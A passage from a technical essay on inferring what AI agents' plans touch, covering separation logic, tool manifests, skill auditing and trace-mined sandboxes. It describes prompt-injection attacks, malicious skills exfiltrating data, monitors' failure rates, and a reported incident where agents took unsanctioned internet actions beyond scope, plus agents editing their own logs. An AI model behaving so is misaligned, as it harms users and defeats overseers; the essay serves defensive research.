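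Planning researchers worked out what a plan requires of its starting state decades before anyone built agents from language models. STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described the world as a set of facts and each action by the facts it required, added and deleted. In 1972, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson's *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* showed how to generalise a STRIPS plan by replacing its specific objects with parameters, and store the result in a format called a triangle table.

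A triangle table has a row for each action and sorts that action's requirements by where they come from. A simplified one for the first version of the report plan looks like this:

| Action | From the initial state | From create | From query |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | config exists | | |
| create | t is unused | | |
| query | sales exists | t exists | |
| copy | report exists | | t holds the result |
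| delete | | t exists | |

Like the anti-frames, the first column lists what the plan needs but does not itself supply. STRIPS could use the whole table as a single large action in later plans, much as an analyser reuses a procedure's summary.

The table also helps with execution. Starting at copy, for example, requires the entries in the last two rows to be true, so the robot's controller can skip the earlier steps if they already are. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an executor, PLANEX1, that runs only the part of a plan still necessary for the task and repeats parts that did not have the intended result. This is an early form of the run-time check that the value-dependent plan needs. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call the robot, its environment and its tasks quite simple by 1993 standards. PLANEX1 had a small, known set of facts to test, whereas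 an agent with access to a company's files does not.

Replacing specific objects with parameters also brings back the problem of aliases. A plan that worked with two different files may fail, or destroy data, when both parameters refer to the same file.

*Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) describes how another planner, PRODIGY, reused the reasoning behind its solutions to earlier problems. PRODIGY had to judge whether a new problem resembled a stored one. A simple similarity measure compares all the facts in the two starting states, which gives weight to irrelevant ones. According to notes on the work in Cognitive Science Summaries, an online collection, a "foot-print" measure traces the derivation of the old solution and counts only the starting facts that contributed to the goal. The notes list speedups of 1.5 and 2.0 for the simpler measure, and 2.0 and 2.6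 for the footprint measure.

PRODIGY's footprint can be smaller than the one bi-abduction finds. In the first version of the report plan, the agent reads config but never uses its content. PRODIGY's measure would leave config out because it doesn't contribute to the report, while bi-abduction includes it because the plan accesses it. For a user worried about what an agent reads, bi-abduction's footprint is more informative.

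### A contract for every tool

Every tool in the report plan had a contract, every resource had a name, and the plan was fixed before it ran. Real agents may not meet these conditions.

Few tools come with contracts. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and describes each one in ordinary language. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) points out that the protocol defines messages and roles but leaves access control to developers. Many servers run on the user's machine with all the privileges of the agent that started them.

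If a tool has no contract, the analyser has to assume what it touches. Abductor assumes that unavailable library code has no side effects. This would be a bad default for an agent's tools, because the inferred footprint would omit everything the unknown tool touches. The cautious default is to assume that the tool may touch anything it can reach, but then a single unknown tool makes the whole plan's footprint nearly useless.

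AgentBound derives a manifest from a server's source code as a coarse substitute for a contract. The manifest lists capabilities such as reading files, writing files, reading environment variables or making outgoing network connections. Bühler and colleagues adapted this vocabulary from Android's permissions for desktop computers. The language model GPT-5 mini examines the code and documentation five times and drafts a manifest each time. GPT-5, which also has access to the code, then merges the drafts.

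They ran this on 296 of the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub (the other four did not download properly). According to the manifests, 83.1% of the servers make outgoing network connections, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. Generating every manifest twice, once with AgentBound's vocabulary and once with Android's, cost $99.25.

To check the results, Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. Their headline accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 accepted manifests out of the 21 on which developers reached a verdict, with another four still under discussion. The sample is small, and developers who reply may differ from those who don't. One developer objected that the server should have access only to the environment variables it uses, not all of them. Another objected that the server never needed to read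 local files.

Two of the paper's authors also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours. Counting each of 17 capabilities for each server as one decision, the generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816, or 96.4%. This figure flatters the method, because most servers lack most capabilities and every correct "no" counts. A stricter measure is that 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. (The paper gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. With more omissions than additions, recall should be the lower of the two, unless these are averages over servers.)

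AgentBound runs each server in an isolated container that blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list, so a missing capability stops the server from working but doesn't expose the user's data. If the manifest lists too much, the server gets access it doesn't need. The method can't guarantee that a manifest is correct, because it relies on a language model's analysis of the code rather than a proof.

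A manifest also doesn't name particular files or websites. It might list file reading and file writing, and when the agent first runs, the user approves read access to one folder and write access to one file. AgentBound thus fills in the value-dependent part of the footprint at run time. This let the container block a malicious version of a Google Maps server, even though it needed the same capability as the benign version, outgoing network access. The malicious server assembled a numeric network address from character codes while running and sent requests there instead of to Google, but the user had approved only Google's address.

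### Names for resources

The second condition holds for most files and database tables, but different names, unlike different memory addresses, can refer to the same data. Two file paths may lead to the same file through a link, and a database view may draw on a table with a different name. In the report plan, comparing the text of c with "sales" would miss such a case, so the executor has to find the resource behind each name before comparing.

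Some tools do not work with named resources. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that operates a web browser and is asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Within GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. But its tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a contract for a click could specify almost nothing about its effect, which depends on what is on the screen at that position.

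One solution is to describe the effects at another level, such as the requests that a browser sends to websites. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, which controls browser agents by examining these requests. Whatever clicks the agent uses to post a comment, the resulting request identifies the issue. The website's developers help specify what each request means, so this approach also depends on someone supplying contracts.

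A footprint doesn't need to list every name in advance. Suppose the agent must summarise issue 745 and every issue it links to. The agent learns the names of the linked issues only by reading issue 745. A recursive predicate could describe the whole group, just as list(x) describes a chain of cells at unknown addresses, provided the agent plans to follow only this kind of link.

### Fixed plans and adaptive agents

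An analyser can examine an agent's whole plan before it runs only if the agent writes that plan in advance. In the common ReAct ("reason and act") design, the model chooses one action, reads the result, and then chooses the next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this with plan-then-execute designs, in which one component writes the whole plan and another carries it out. A third component can check the plan in between, and the paper mentions static analysis as one way to do so. It also describes a framework called ACE that already checks plans against rules about permitted information flows before execution.

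For a ReAct agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, "there is no fixed program to analyze". If such an agent has the five tools from the report plan and chooses their arguments itself, it might read any file, query any table or delete anything the delete tool can reach. A precondition computed before its first step has to include all those resources. The only footprint valid in advance may be everything the tools can reach, which a user could work out from the list of tools without any analysis.

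An analyser could still infer the footprint of each action just before it runs. This would help block a particular call, but it comes too late for a user who wants to know, before the task starts, everything it will touch.

An agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue, for example, may have good reason to adapt if it discovers that the issue depends on another, since a helpful summary would cover both. A fixed plan can allow for this only if the planner anticipated it. Plan-then-execute designs often let the agent write a new plan when the first one fails. The original footprint covers only the original plan, but the analyser can infer a new footprint from the new plan.

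Some designs fall in between. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools the current step needs. In their example, the agent has a calculator while it computes a total and gets access to email only when it has to send the result. They also describe agents that follow a fixed overall plan but use ReAct within each step. If such an agent handled the query step of the report plan with only a query tool, that step's footprint would be the whole database plus t, which is more than the sales table but excludes the user's other files.

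CaMeL and FIDES, two designs meant to resist malicious instructions hidden in data, come closest to what bi-abduction needs. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the agent first writes code for the task, and an analysis tool can examine that code before it runs. They note that this assumes tools with clear meanings, which clicks and keystrokes lack. They also list a suitable, analysable language for agents' plans as an open research question.

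Because the plan is a program, it can contain branches. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an agent that sends an email only if a bank balance exceeds a threshold, so the email would reveal something about the balance. CaMeL blocks this version, but its monitor follows only the branch the run takes, and the email gets through in a variant that sets variables on different branches. Analyzing the code before the run covers every branch, so the resulting footprint would include both the bank account and the email service. The footprint would not show that the email reveals something about the balance, because it doesn't track how information flows.

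Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to theirs, and that turning on its policy checks halves its utility on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this kind. They are promoting a rival system, but the reported loss illustrates how checks can also block useful work.

A plan's footprint can change even when its steps are fixed. In plan-then-execute designs, the agent writes the plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't add a step. But the instruction can still alter the data that passes from one step to the next, as Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge. If that data is a path, such as c in the report plan, an attacker can choose which file the agent overwrites without changing the plan. The run-time check is therefore most important for names that come from untrusted data.

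### Instructions packaged as skills

An agent skill is a package that extends what an agent can do. It contains a description, instructions in ordinary language and often scripts. The instructions resemble a plan written in advance, except that the model interprets them and the path it takes depends on the user's request. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for actions a skill performs but the request doesn't call for.

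One example is a skill that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the skill needs to read local records and display the result. The skill also contains instructions for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect details about the computer, its network settings and its command history.

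SkillScope builds a graph of the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts. Each action consists of an operation and an object, such as "send" and "report", and the edges show the order of actions, the flow of data and the calls from instructions to scripts. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose and marks the suspicious ones. These steps all happen before the skill runs, and the operations and objects along a path through the graph form a rough footprint.

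In the next stage, SkillScope follows the paths that lead to a suspicious action and generates user requests that should trigger them. For each request, it runs the skill in an isolated environment, once as written and once with the action removed. A language model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. SkillScope reports the action if the request did not authorise it or the task did not need it. The second test would also flag the unused read of config in the report plan, if that file held sensitive data.

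Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 200 skills, half of which contained such excessive actions. SkillScope correctly identified 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the others, for an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.53%. The analysis before execution found 281 of the 289 excessive actions, but it also marked 129 harmless ones. When they replaced the test runs with a model's judgement based on static evidence alone, the F1 score fell to 79.22%. Here, the static graph was good at locating actions that might be excessive, but evidence from runs made it much easier to decide correctly whether a task needed them.

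SkillScope analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, just under 10%. A manual check of 300 flagged skills suggested that about 94% of these reports were right. The instructions were responsible in 5,541 skills and the scripts in 1,498, with 449 skills counted in both, so an analyser that examined only code would miss most of them.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the request requires it. On the labelled skills, this reduced instances of excessive actions from 472 to 54, but 13 of the 95 skills still performed at least one. Some of the new conditions are sentences in the instructions, which the model sometimes overlooked. AgentBound's containers don't depend on the model following instructions, but they can't limit it to the permitted actions that a particular request needs.

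### Separation logic for tool calls

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a system that uses preconditions and postconditions in the logical sense, which AgentBound and SkillScope do not. A person writes a precondition and postcondition for each tool in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The language model proposes a tool call, and a small program checks the precondition, runs the tool and checks the postcondition. A sequence of calls gets a certificate if every check succeeds and each call starts in the state where the previous one ended.

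Koomullil tested this on file operations in a sandbox, with nine tools and conditions such as "the path is inside the sandbox" and "the user owns the file". Koomullil first planned to hide malicious instructions in what the agent read, but more than 95% of the time GPT-5 refused to follow them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe calls directly. The system blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The system allowed all six legitimate calls that changed files.

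Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, so the result counts as a failure. Five of the six calls that got through were deletions. The contract allowed up to five, and the system blocked the sixth deletion in that sequence. The other call moved a recently changed file, and the contract for that tool had no condition on the file's age. All six calls met the contracts as written. With so few calls the percentages are imprecise, but these cases show that the quality of a check is limited by the quality of its contract. A precondition that bi-abduction inferred from these contracts would have the same limitation.

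The proposal sketches the use of separation logic only as future work. Each certificate would mention only the resources that its action reads and writes, and frame rules would allow it to hold in a larger state. Koomullil does not develop or test these rules, and the system does not infer what a whole plan needs.

None of these systems runs bi-abduction on an agent's plan, though others may. If the file report were missing when the report plan began, a system that checks each call just before it runs would create t, query the sales table, and stop at the copy step, leaving t on the disk. An executor with the inferred precondition could detect the missing file before running the first step.

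## Inferring a footprint from execution traces

An agent that chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one has no plan to analyse in advance, but its runs still leave traces. The trace footprint is the union of the resources that the agent accessed over all observed runs. If Rᵢ is the set of resources accessed in run i, the trace footprint after n runs is

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Suppose an agent with tools for files and database tables produces a sales report three times, without a fixed plan:

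| Run | Resources accessed |
|---|---|
| 1 | config, sales, /tmp/a1, report |
| 2 | config, sales, /tmp/a2, report |
| 3 | config, sales, returns, report |

The trace footprint contains six resources: config, sales, returns, report and the two temporary files. A more detailed log would also record the operation, so that reading the sales table and overwriting it count as separate entries.

Unlike bi-abduction, this method needs no tool contracts. The logging program can run below the tools, in the operating system or the database, where it also records accesses that a tool's description omits. A trace contains concrete names too. When config holds the output path, bi-abduction can only represent that path by the symbol c, but a trace includes the name of the file the agent overwrote.

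However, traces cover only observed runs. A precondition found by bi-abduction covers every run from the states it admits, whereas a trace footprint is under-approximate. The agent did access everything in it, but the next run may access something else. The table doesn't show why the third run read the returns table, or whether a fourth might read the customers' addresses.

The footprint also depends on the log being complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and using agents' traces and finds that few of the systems report any way to detect tampering. An agent that can edit its own log can remove an access from its footprint.

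### Forbidding what testing never reached

Security researchers were inferring footprints from traces before language-model agents existed. In *Mining Sandboxes*, Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller (2016) ran Android apps on automatically generated tests and recorded the resources each app accessed. Their prototype, Boxmate, then blocked the app from accessing any other resources. Boxmate needed less than an hour per app, and users had to confirm few or no additional accesses when using the app's common functions.

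*Test Complement Exclusion*, a talk on the same idea, explains why the blocking matters. However many tests a program passes, it may still do something new later. If a sandbox forbids whatever the tests never reached, that new behaviour can't take effect. But the sandbox also blocks legitimate functions that the tests missed.

*Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) applied the method to containers, which isolate server programs from one another. It recorded the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system's kernel) made during testing and blocked all others. The paper acknowledges that testing may be incomplete and that malicious behaviour is still possible.

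Other researchers used mined sandboxes to detect malware in repackaged apps, which are modified copies of real apps. They tested the original app and recorded its calls to sensitive operations, such as reading the phone's location. They then tested the copy and classified it as malware if it made any sensitive call that the original had not. Early results were encouraging. According to *Exploring the Use of Static and Dynamic Analysis* (2021), one comparison found that each test generator identified at most 70% of the malware in 102 app pairs, and all the generators together identified 77.

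In *Scaling Up*, Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 4,076 pairs. They ran each app three times for three minutes, and counted a copy as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. The F1 score fell from 0.89 on the original 102 pairs to 0.54. The method missed 1,720 of 2,895 malicious copies and wrongly flagged 220 of the other 1,181.

Much of the failure comes from one malware family, gappusin, where the method missed 1,170 of 1,337 samples. Handrick and colleagues analyzed 30 of them and found that none requested additional permissions. In 29, the attackers had changed one of the app's methods so that it could download a different file. The original app already made the sensitive calls this required, so the modified copy stayed within its footprint, and longer testing would not have exposed it.

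A footprint that included the address of each download might have distinguished these copies from the originals. AgentBound's container stopped a malicious map server in a similar way, by checking the address the server contacted. But a more detailed footprint also blocks more legitimate runs, because harmless details change from one run to the next.

### From observed names to patterns

In the sales example, a sandbox that allows exactly the six observed resources would stop the agent as soon as it named a temporary file /tmp/a3. To avoid this, the sandbox can replace the two observed names with a pattern. Several patterns fit:

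| Pattern | Allows /tmp/a3 | Allows /tmp/payroll |
|---|---|---|
| /tmp/a1 and /tmp/a2 only | No | No |
| /tmp/a followed by a number | Yes | No |
| /tmp/* (any file in /tmp) | Yes | Yes |
| Any file | Yes | Yes |

Abductor made a similar guess when it replaced a few list cells with a list of any length, but it could check the guess in its second pass through the code. A tool that has only traces cannot run such a pass.

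Further runs can show that a pattern is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. If the agent uses /tmp/b1, the second pattern is too narrow. But if a pattern includes /tmp/payroll and the agent never opens that file, the traces still fit the pattern. If fit to the traces were the only criterion, "any file" would always be among the best patterns. Someone therefore has to limit the patterns in advance, for example by listing the acceptable ones and having the tool choose the narrowest that fits.

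The order of events in a trace can suggest a better rule. In both runs, the agent created its temporary file before using it, so a sandbox could allow any file in /tmp that the agent has created during the current run. This rule allows /tmp/a3 and excludes a payroll file that another program left there. In the notation of the report plan, the rule corresponds to the precondition unused(t), with t somewhere in /tmp. Bi-abduction derived unused(t) from the contract of the create tool, whereas here it is a guess from two examples. A sandbox can still enforce it by keeping a list of the files the agent creates in each run.

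### Separation logic from observed heaps

Traces can also contain the contents of memory. Daikon, an early tool that uses such traces, infers likely preconditions and postconditions by testing a fixed set of formulas against values observed during runs. *SLING* (2019), by Ton Chanh Le, Guolong Zheng and ThanhVu Nguyen, extended the approach to separation logic for C programs that use the heap.

Suppose tests call the earlier procedure free_list on lists with zero, one and three cells. The formula list(x) describes the heap at the start of all three runs, and emp describes the heap at the end. A tool that looks for formulas true of every observed heap can propose {list(x)} free_list(x) {emp} without examining the code.

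The same reasoning fails for needs_even_list, which moves two cells at a time and faults on lists of odd length. If the tests use only lists of two and four cells, list(x) again describes every starting heap and no run faults. Abductor's second pass rejects this precondition, but the observed heaps are all consistent with it.

Observed heaps can also contain more than the footprint. When a program appends list y to list x, both lists are in memory at the start of every run, but the program never reads a cell of y. A formula for the whole observed heap would include list(y). To exclude it, the tool has to record which cells the program accessed.

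### Contracts from a language model, checked by fuzzing

In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) of Bloomberg combine traces with a language model. Their system, Spec-Agent, writes preconditions and postconditions for C++ functions, and they call each pair a contract.

Spec-Agent first decides which kind of logic a function needs. It checks the code for loops, which usually need quantifiers such as "for every element". It also traces the heap while running the function's existing tests, and selects separation logic if the function uses dynamic memory. The trace therefore helps Spec-Agent choose the logic for the contract but doesn't determine the contract's content.

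A language model then writes a candidate from the source code, any documentation, the grammar of the chosen logic and up to ten worked examples. Spec-Agent withholds the tests from the model and uses them only to check the result.

To check a candidate, Spec-Agent turns it into an assertion that the program evaluates as it runs. For x ↦ n, the assertion tests whether the cell at address x contains n. For P * Q, it collects the addresses that each side refers to and tests that the two sets do not overlap. Spec-Agent then uses fuzzing, which runs a function on many automatically generated inputs. To prepare for this, a coding agent replaces the fixed inputs in the project's own tests with generated ones.

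If an input violates the assertion, the model receives that input and tries again. Spec-Agent also rejects a candidate that doesn't use the selected logic, such as one that never mentions memory when the function uses the heap. In a test on one library, most of the improvement came in the first five attempts, and there was little after 20.

Suresh and colleagues tested Spec-Agent on two of Bloomberg's open-source libraries, BDE and BlazingMQ. These are the results for the best of the four language models they tried:

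| | BDE | BlazingMQ |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 651 | 508 |
| Functions with a valid contract | 85.87% | 77.73% |
| Valid contracts that reduce to "true" | 5.84% | 16.94% |
| Functions whose code did not compile with the assertion | 14.13% | 22.27% |

"Valid" means that the contract passed every test execution. The third row matters because a contract that reduces to "true" passes any test and gives no information. Without such contracts, the success rates are about 81% and 65%. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, produced valid contracts for 81.48% and 66.69% of the functions with the model Opus 4.6. On BDE it cost $41 in tokens, compared with $4 for Spec-Agent.

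Few of the contracts use separation logic. The breakdown by logic is for a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, whose overall results were similar. Of its valid contracts, 65 of 554 on BDE and 30 of 389 on BlazingMQ use separation logic. The rest describe values and conditions but not memory.

Even a contract written in separation logic may omit part of the footprint. One published example covers a function that writes a formatted message into a buffer. The precondition requires the buffer to consist of separate memory cells, one for each byte. The function must also read the format string, but the contract requires only that the pointer to it not be null. A separation-logic triple with this precondition would be false, because a non-null pointer may hold an address with no cell. Fuzzing would not expose the omission if, as is presumably the case, the project's tests, from which the fuzzing inputs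 are adapted, always supply a valid string.

Fuzzing can show that a contract is wrong by finding an input that violates it, but it can't prove a contract correct, because an untested input might still violate it. Suresh and colleagues therefore call their check a pseudo-oracle. Of the contracts that had already passed the projects' unit tests, fuzzing rejected 0.4% for BDE and 8.0% for BlazingMQ. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 100 contracts from each library and found no incorrect ones, although their review was not a proof either. Some of the valid contracts cover only part of what a function does, and Spec-Agent had the most difficulty finding complete contracts when they required both quantifiers and separation logic.

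### Bounds learned from an agent's past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a mined sandbox to AI agents. It learns from past runs which tool calls are normal for a particular agent, and blocks calls that look like the result of malicious instructions hidden in data, such as an email.

Agent-Sentry records whether each argument of a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. A list of resources from past runs would not be enough. In one test, users ask the agent to email lily.white@gmail.com in some runs, and an attacker tries to make it email the same address in others. Including the address in the list would let the attack succeed, but leaving it out would make the legitimate tasks fail.

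Agent-Sentry decides whether to allow a call in up to three steps. First, a classifier examines the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments, and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For an ambiguous call, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appear in past legitimate runs and come from a trusted source. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request. One version of the classifier uses machine learning on 17 features of the trace, and the other uses rules made from 11 hand-written tests.

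Sequeira and colleagues built a collection of 5,380 traces from seven agents, including 2,081 in which an attack succeeded. They also tested Agent-Sentry on traces from the original tasks of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the table, a false block is a legitimate run that Agent-Sentry stopped.

| Tested on | Learned from | Classifier | False blocks | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
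| New collection | Other traces in the collection | Machine learning | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| New collection | Other traces in the collection | Rules | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Existing benchmarks | New collection only | Machine learning | 35.6% | 9.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | New collection only | Rules | 20.9% | 5.0% |
| Existing benchmarks | Other traces from the same benchmarks | Rules | 12.9% | 6.8% |

The abstract gives better figures for the existing benchmarks, with 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but there the rules were tested on the same traces they were learned from. The last row of the table is therefore the fairer result.

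The increase in false blocks from 3.6% to 35.6% shows how much the method depends on familiar requests. In the new collection, most requests state at least one important detail, such as the account to pay. In the two older benchmarks, a typical request tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill described there, so every detail comes from an untrusted source. Such a request resembles an attack to a classifier trained on requests that state important details themselves. The increase in missed attacks was smaller, but the new collection takes its attack goals from those benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how Agent-Sentry would handle new kinds of attack.

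For comparison, Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent, which enforces explicit rules about tool use. On the new collection, it blocked 30.8% of legitimate runs and missed 2.3% of attacks. On the existing benchmarks, it blocked 6.3% of legitimate runs and missed 11.6% of attacks. CaMeL, which writes code for the task before reading untrusted data, missed 0.7% of attacks on the existing benchmarks but blocked 69.0% of legitimate runs. How many false blocks are acceptable depends on how much harm an attack could do.

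A further weakness of Agent-Sentry is that the language model running the agent also labels the source of each argument in the traces, and an attack may influence those labels. The system checks whether a value appears in its labelled source, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the problem. They also expect that a careful attacker could imitate a normal run.

Past runs can also contain accesses that the task never required. *Aletheia* (2026) tests for these in coding agents, whose instructions may request permissions for a software project. It runs the same task in one sandbox with all the requested permissions and in others that each lack some of them, then compares whether the agent completes the task. SkillScope similarly removes one suspicious action at a time in its test runs. Both methods can reduce a footprint, but they need extra runs.

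### Estimating what the next run will add

Although traces can't show what the next run will access, they do give an estimate of how many new resources it will involve. Let Q₁ be the number of resources that appear in exactly one of n runs. The expected number of new resources in the next run is about

Q₁ / n

To see why, we can treat each of the n runs in turn as if it had come last. It would have added to the footprint only the resources that no other run accessed. These resources total Q₁ over all n runs, so the average run would have added Q₁/n. If the next run resembles the others, it should add about the same number, or very slightly fewer because it has one more run before it.

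Suppose that after 200 runs, six resources have each appeared in only one run. The estimated number of new resources in the next run is 6/200 = 0.03. The chance that a run contains any new resource is no greater than the expected number of them, so a sandbox that blocks everything outside the footprint would interrupt at most roughly 3% of runs. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six resources, and it doesn't predict whether the next new resource will be another temporary file or the payroll database.

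The estimate depends on how the log names resources. If each of the 200 runs also creates a temporary file with a unique name, Q₁ rises to 206 and the estimate becomes 1.03 new resources per run. A sandbox that enforced this footprint would interrupt nearly every run, however long the observation lasted. Replacing the temporary names with a single pattern brings the estimate back to 0.03.

Even if a particular event of concern, such as the agent opening the payroll database, appears in none of the n runs, the runs bound its probability. If the event has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So, with 95% confidence, p is at most about 3/n.

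For 200 runs, the bound is 1.5%. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 times a day could open the payroll database 150 times a day. To lower the bound to one run in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs in which the agent never opens the database.

### Ten runs out of 122

Counts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, show how easily a small test can miss such an event. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers tests of seven models on two simulated computer networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse for cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

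That is a rate of 8.2%. If 20 independent runs each had this probability, the chance that none would contain an unsanctioned action is

(1 − 10/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.18

About 18% of the time, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have seen nothing wrong. The chance varies greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol account for all the affected runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of none in 20 runs at the same rate |
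|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 56% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | – |

The other five models had no occurrences between them. The rule for zero occurrences gives an upper bound of about 7% on their combined rate, so their true rate could be almost as high as the overall one.

These calculations assume independent runs, but AISI's runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and files on the internet, and agents in later runs found and used them. An unsanctioned action in one run could therefore make another more likely. Such clustering makes a set of 20 runs more likely to contain either no unsanctioned actions or several, so the true chance of seeing none is probably higher than 18%.

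Longer testing would make the problem more likely to appear in the traces, but it would not keep the unsanctioned resources out of the footprint, because a trace footprint includes whatever the agent accessed, permitted or not. If the traces included one of the ten affected runs, a sandbox built from their union would allow the same access again. The method of Jamrozik and colleagues has the same limitation. It protects against changes in an app's behaviour after testing, but the sandbox would still allow any harmful access that occurred during the tests.

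### When the next run differs from the past ones

Both estimates assume that future runs resemble past ones. A new model breaks this assumption even if the tools and task stay the same. AISI (2026) reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. Two hundred clean runs of an earlier model would not support the 1.5% bound for Astra.

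A changed prompt can have a similar effect. In the Agent-Sentry tests, a different style of request increased false blocks tenfold. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to complete the task. AISI lists the error as a contributing factor in the agents' unsanctioned actions, though agents also took such actions in some runs without it.

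Adversarial inputs are worse, because an attacker doesn't choose them at random. Suppose we run an agent on 200 ordinary emails, none of which contains a hidden instruction that would make it open the payroll database. Those runs bound how often the agent will open the database when it reads similar emails, but they provide no bound for an email that an attacker wrote to make it do so, where the rate could be as high as 100%.

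A sandbox that blocks everything outside the footprint will still block the payroll database under a new model, a new prompt or an attack, but the estimate of how often it will interrupt legitimate work no longer holds. An attacker can still do harm with resources inside the footprint, as the gappusin apps did. After a change of model or prompt, the operator has to restart the count of runs from zero. The operator should then also log the attempts that the sandbox blocks, because otherwise the new traces will contain only resources in the old footprint.

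## What an inferred footprint leaves out

Boxmate blocked every resource that an app had not accessed during testing, and AgentBound blocks every capability missing from a manifest that language models derive from a server's code. Both use an inferred footprint as a permission. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The footprint covers everything the system touches.
2. The sandbox blocks everything else.
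3. Whatever the system can still do is therefore acceptable.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that the system touches only what it may touch, and no analysis of code or traces can establish that. If the code contains a mistake, the footprint covers the mistake too. (AgentBound partly avoids the problem by asking the user to approve particular folders and websites, which brings in a judgement from outside the code.)

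### A logout procedure that frees too much

Suppose a server keeps a record for each user session, and each record contains the address of a cache that all sessions share. Logging out should free the session's record, but the programmer has written this:

```
logout(s):
    c := [s]
    free(c)
    free(s)
```

An analyser that starts from emp needs a cell at s for the first line and a cell at the address stored there for the second. It infers

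{s ↦ C * C ↦ –} logout(s) {emp}

This triple is valid because logout frees the session record and the cache without a memory fault if both exist. The precondition includes the cache because the code accesses it, so a sandbox built from this footprint would let logout free the cache every time.

The mistake may still come to light in a caller. Take a procedure that logs out two sessions:

```
close_both(s, r):
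    logout(s)
    logout(r)
```

The fast abduction search ignores most aliasing, so the analyser infers the precondition

s ↦ C * C ↦ – * r ↦ D * D ↦ –

which requires two separate caches. Now suppose a caller of close_both creates both sessions with the same cache. Its state has one cache cell where the precondition requires two, and assuming a second cell at the same address produces a contradiction. The caller gets no specification, and a programmer who investigates may trace the problem back to logout.

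This works only if the analysed code handles both sessions together. A web server may process each logout as a separate request, so that no procedure holds two sessions. The other users of the cache may also be separate programs. The rest of the system may even tolerate the loss. If the cache is a disk folder that applications rebuild when it is missing, nothing fails, but everyone waits longer. An agent's plan has no calling code in which the conflict could surface.

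A programmer could expose the mistake directly by writing a specification in which the cache survives:

{s ↦ C * C ↦ –} logout(s) {C ↦ –}

The analyser can't prove this triple, because the code frees C. But the programmer has stated in the triple what logout is allowed to do, and that information was not in the code.

### The values written to a permitted place

A footprint doesn't specify what the system writes, even if every place in it is permitted. An agent that adds a row to a payments table has the same footprint whether it pays $100 or $100,000. A postcondition can describe the new value, as report ↦ q(v) does in the report plan, but a sandbox that checks only a list of places would accept either payment.

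Some rules constrain values in several places together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. If both spend these amounts at the same time, they exceed the budget by $5,000.

Suppose two agents share a budget, and each records its spending in its own ledger. Their footprints are disjoint, so separation logic treats their actions as independent. Both agents can meet their own specifications and still exceed the budget together, because the budget limits the sum of the two ledgers and neither footprint contains both.

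### State that matters without being accessed

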